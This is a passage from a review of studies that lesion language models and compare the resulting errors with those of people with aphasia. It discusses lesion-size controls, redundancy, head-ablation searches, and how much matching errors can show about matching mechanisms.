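| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
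| Other (repetition, set phrases, off-topic) | 32.3% | 33.4% | 14.2% |

Roll and colleagues conclude that the damaged models are largely unlike patients, and the table supports this. It also shows that the damaged models are very similar to intact ones. Small models often repeat themselves when they always choose the most probable token, as these did. The averages also include mild damage and damage to late layers, which had almost no effect. The contrast with patients therefore mostly reflects how these models write when intact, and reveals less about how damage affects them.

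The best match for Broca's aphasia was damage to one feed-forward matrix, with a similarity of 0.67 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of symptoms. The best match for Wernicke's aphasia was damage to another feed-forward matrix, with a similarity of 0.59. But the speech of people without aphasia had a similarity of 0.70 with damage to an attention matrix. After correction for the number of comparisons, only anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words, had a significant match.

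*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Roll's conclusion with that of Yang and colleagues. The two are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Yang and colleagues searched for the best match to each patient's single-word answers, while Roll and colleagues averaged over all their lesions. The *Lens* study used a search too, but with a classifier that could also reject an answer as a "model scramble", meaning a loop, stray brackets or other noise that no patient would produce. It looked for attention heads whose removal made a model tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, like a person with aphasia:

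1. Remove each head alone, and rank the heads by the probability of the target type that the classifier gives the resulting answer.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the probability exceeds 50%.
3. Put back every head that the result does not need.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers. On 42 combinations, the search succeeded in 38 and an earlier method succeeded in 2. The earlier method chose weights by their gradients and judged answers by their similarity to patients' speech, a measure that had apparently misclassified a good deal of noise as aphasia.

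However, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended syndrome in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts that the search had not used. Huang's five heads kept their effect on new examples of the same task, but the search had fitted these lesions to a single answer.

### Size, specificity and redundancy

| Study | Comparison at equal size | General or specific loss | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
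| Wang and colleagues | Random components, equal in number | Total score only | No test |
| Fridriksson and colleagues | None | Excluded models that almost never responded | No test; one layer at a time |
| Yang and colleagues | None between layers | Compared damage to naming-related units with damage to the whole layer | No test; one layer at a time |
| Roll and colleagues | Number of weights, symptoms, change in output and in the residual stream | Removed the overall rate of symptoms | Several layers at once in one larger model |
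| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Other search methods | Other prompts and exam questions | Restored heads, but no search for backups |

Removing equal numbers of experts is a weak control in a mixture-of-experts model. An expert that the model rarely uses receives little gradient, so the ranking by Wang and colleagues favours experts that the model uses often, and removing those is likely to do more harm whatever their function. A better control set would need to contain experts that the model uses as often as the top-ranked ones.

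Roll and colleagues went furthest in matching lesion size. In two models, they paired 96 feed-forward lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that changed the next-token probabilities by nearly the same amount. The median distance between the paired profiles was 28.3 points, and matching on the change in the residual stream gave the same figure. The earlier figure of 3.73 points is the distance between averages over hundreds of lesions, while each of the paired profiles comes from only 20 answers, so the two distances are not comparable. If the answers varied independently, a symptom present in 40% of them would differ between two such profiles by about 15 points by chance alone. Comparing pairs of attention lesions matched in the same way would show how much of the 28.3 points is ordinary variation.

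Most of the evidence suggests that the lesions do general damage rather than impair specific functions. When Yang and colleagues restricted the noise to the units that responded most during naming, the share of patients with good matches changed by only about one percentage point. The good matches therefore don't depend on damaging units with a special role in naming. The *Lens* lesions also impaired much more than storytelling. The damaged models got a median of 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact, and the log-probability of the correct answer to exam questions fell by 0.89 nats. For the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller of the Broca and Wernicke lesions were also in the larger one, three times as many as expected by chance. These shared heads may form a common pathway, or they may do general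 work that both kinds of answer need.

Damaging a whole layer makes it especially hard to separate what the layer computes from the signals that pass through it. Heavy noise also adds misleading signals to the residual stream, so after damage to an early layer, intact later layers may produce the deficit. Roll and colleagues found that semantic and syntactic symptoms were most common after damage to early layers, but this does not establish that the model processes meaning and grammar there.

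The clearest sign of redundancy comes from a model with 7 billion parameters. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer. When they damaged several layers at once by zeroing 25% of one feed-forward matrix in each, 41% of answers contained repetition, compared with 2% after the same damage to an attention matrix. Other layers may compensate for a single damaged one, though the test may also be too easy to reveal small losses in a larger model.

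Fridriksson and colleagues report that the first five layers of LLaVA tolerated damage well, and suggest that such layers might be removed to make models smaller. Yang and colleagues found the reverse in the same model, where naming accuracy averaged 20.2% after damage to the first layer and 71.9% after damage to the last. The two studies used different ranges of noise, but that does not obviously explain the reversal. Even if the model could tolerate damage to any one early layer, removing several could severely impair it if those layers compensate for one another.

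The search in the *Lens* study could miss backup heads because it ranks heads by the effect of removing each one alone. The study's restoration tests show that the selected heads act together. Restoring a single head while the model read the prompt ended the aphasia-like answer for a median of 83% of the heads in each lesion, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles and only 13% resembled normal speech. Removing a random direction from the activations also ended the aphasia-like answer in at least 50 of the 54 lesions. Almost any further change seems to disrupt an aphasia-like answer, so disrupting one is poor evidence that a researcher has found its cause.

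### From similar errors to similar mechanisms

If damage to a language model causes semantic errors, as damage to the brain's system for finding words does, this may be evidence that the model finds words in a similar way. The evidence is weaker the more often a model that works differently would make the same errors.

Suppose a search through 200,000 damaged models has a 98% chance of matching a patient if the model names pictures as people do, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. A match then multiplies the odds of a similar mechanism by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. If the 80% were 5% instead, a match would multiply the odds by about 20. Nobody has measured the chance of a match when the mechanisms differ, but every extra model in the search increases it. Yang and colleagues say that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms.

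Matching proportions is also a weak test because a model can make as many semantic errors as a patient but on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the same damaged model and 88 patients made errors on the same pictures. They reasoned that LLaVA selects among words with related meanings but builds its answers from pieces of spelling, with no stage that assembles speech sounds. They therefore expected its semantic errors, but not its formal errors or neologisms, to fall on the same pictures as the patients' errors of that type.

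The model's results largely fit the patients'. Across the 175 pictures, the correlation between the model's rate and the patients' rate was 0.50 for correct answers and 0.32 for semantic errors, but only 0.11 for formal errors and 0.08 for neologisms. For unrelated words, mixed errors, failures to respond and nonwords that sounded like the target, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.44. Comparing rates across pictures is a better test than matching proportions because it could have failed in either direction, although the earlier study had already found formal errors to be the exception.

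The division is less sharp than it appears from these figures. With damage to layer 19 alone, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27. In the same study, correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct answers count as agreement in the tests of four other models.

A correlation across pictures can also arise without a common mechanism, because anything that makes a word hard for both the patients and the model will produce errors on the same pictures. Both had trouble naming stethoscopes and microscopes, for example. Yang and colleagues explain the result for nonwords this way, proposing that patients fail to assemble the sounds of a long word, while the model fails earlier, when it selects the word. Semantic errors could also correlate without a common mechanism. Apart from failures to respond, the patients' most frequent type of error never matched the model's.

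The scoring categories describe only the response, so they don't capture such differences. One damaged model answered "Pair" for a picture of a pear, which counts as a formal error, and another answered "sassd" for a tractor, which counts as a neologism. A patient's neologism may come from a failure to put speech sounds together, which can't be the cause in a model that has no speech sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues similarly note that patients who give no response are often still trying to find the word, whereas the model may have stopped generating text properly.

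Language models can produce aphasia-like text without damage. The *Lens* study computed a single direction from transcripts of people with and without aphasia. Adding it to the activations of an intact model often made the model write like a person with the chosen syndrome. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. Because the network had lost no components, the text is better described as imitation than as a deficit.

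If a model makes errors similar to those of people with aphasia, such errors can occur without the mechanisms the model lacks. For example, some theories explain mixed errors, such as "rat" for a cat, by feedback from a word's sounds to the choice of word. LLaVA has no such feedback but still makes mixed errors, so these errors don't require it, though feedback may explain why people make more of them than chance would predict. Plaut and Shallice's networks similarly showed that crossed deficits can occur without separate modules.

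Differences between the model and patients can be more informative than similarities if they lead to a prediction. If the model's formal errors fall on different pictures because it does not store words by sound, adding a component trained on speech should bring its errors closer to the patients' pattern. Yang and colleagues propose this experiment. Another strong test, which none of these studies ran, would be to choose a damaged model that matches a patient's naming errors and use it to predict the same patient's performance on repetition or comprehension.

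They tried to track recovery in 68 patients with at least four naming sessions. If less noise corresponds to milder aphasia, the best-fitting amount of noise should fall as a patient's naming improves. The correlation between the change in noise and the change in naming was −0.22, in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.067). The patients' naming changed little over the sessions, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect.
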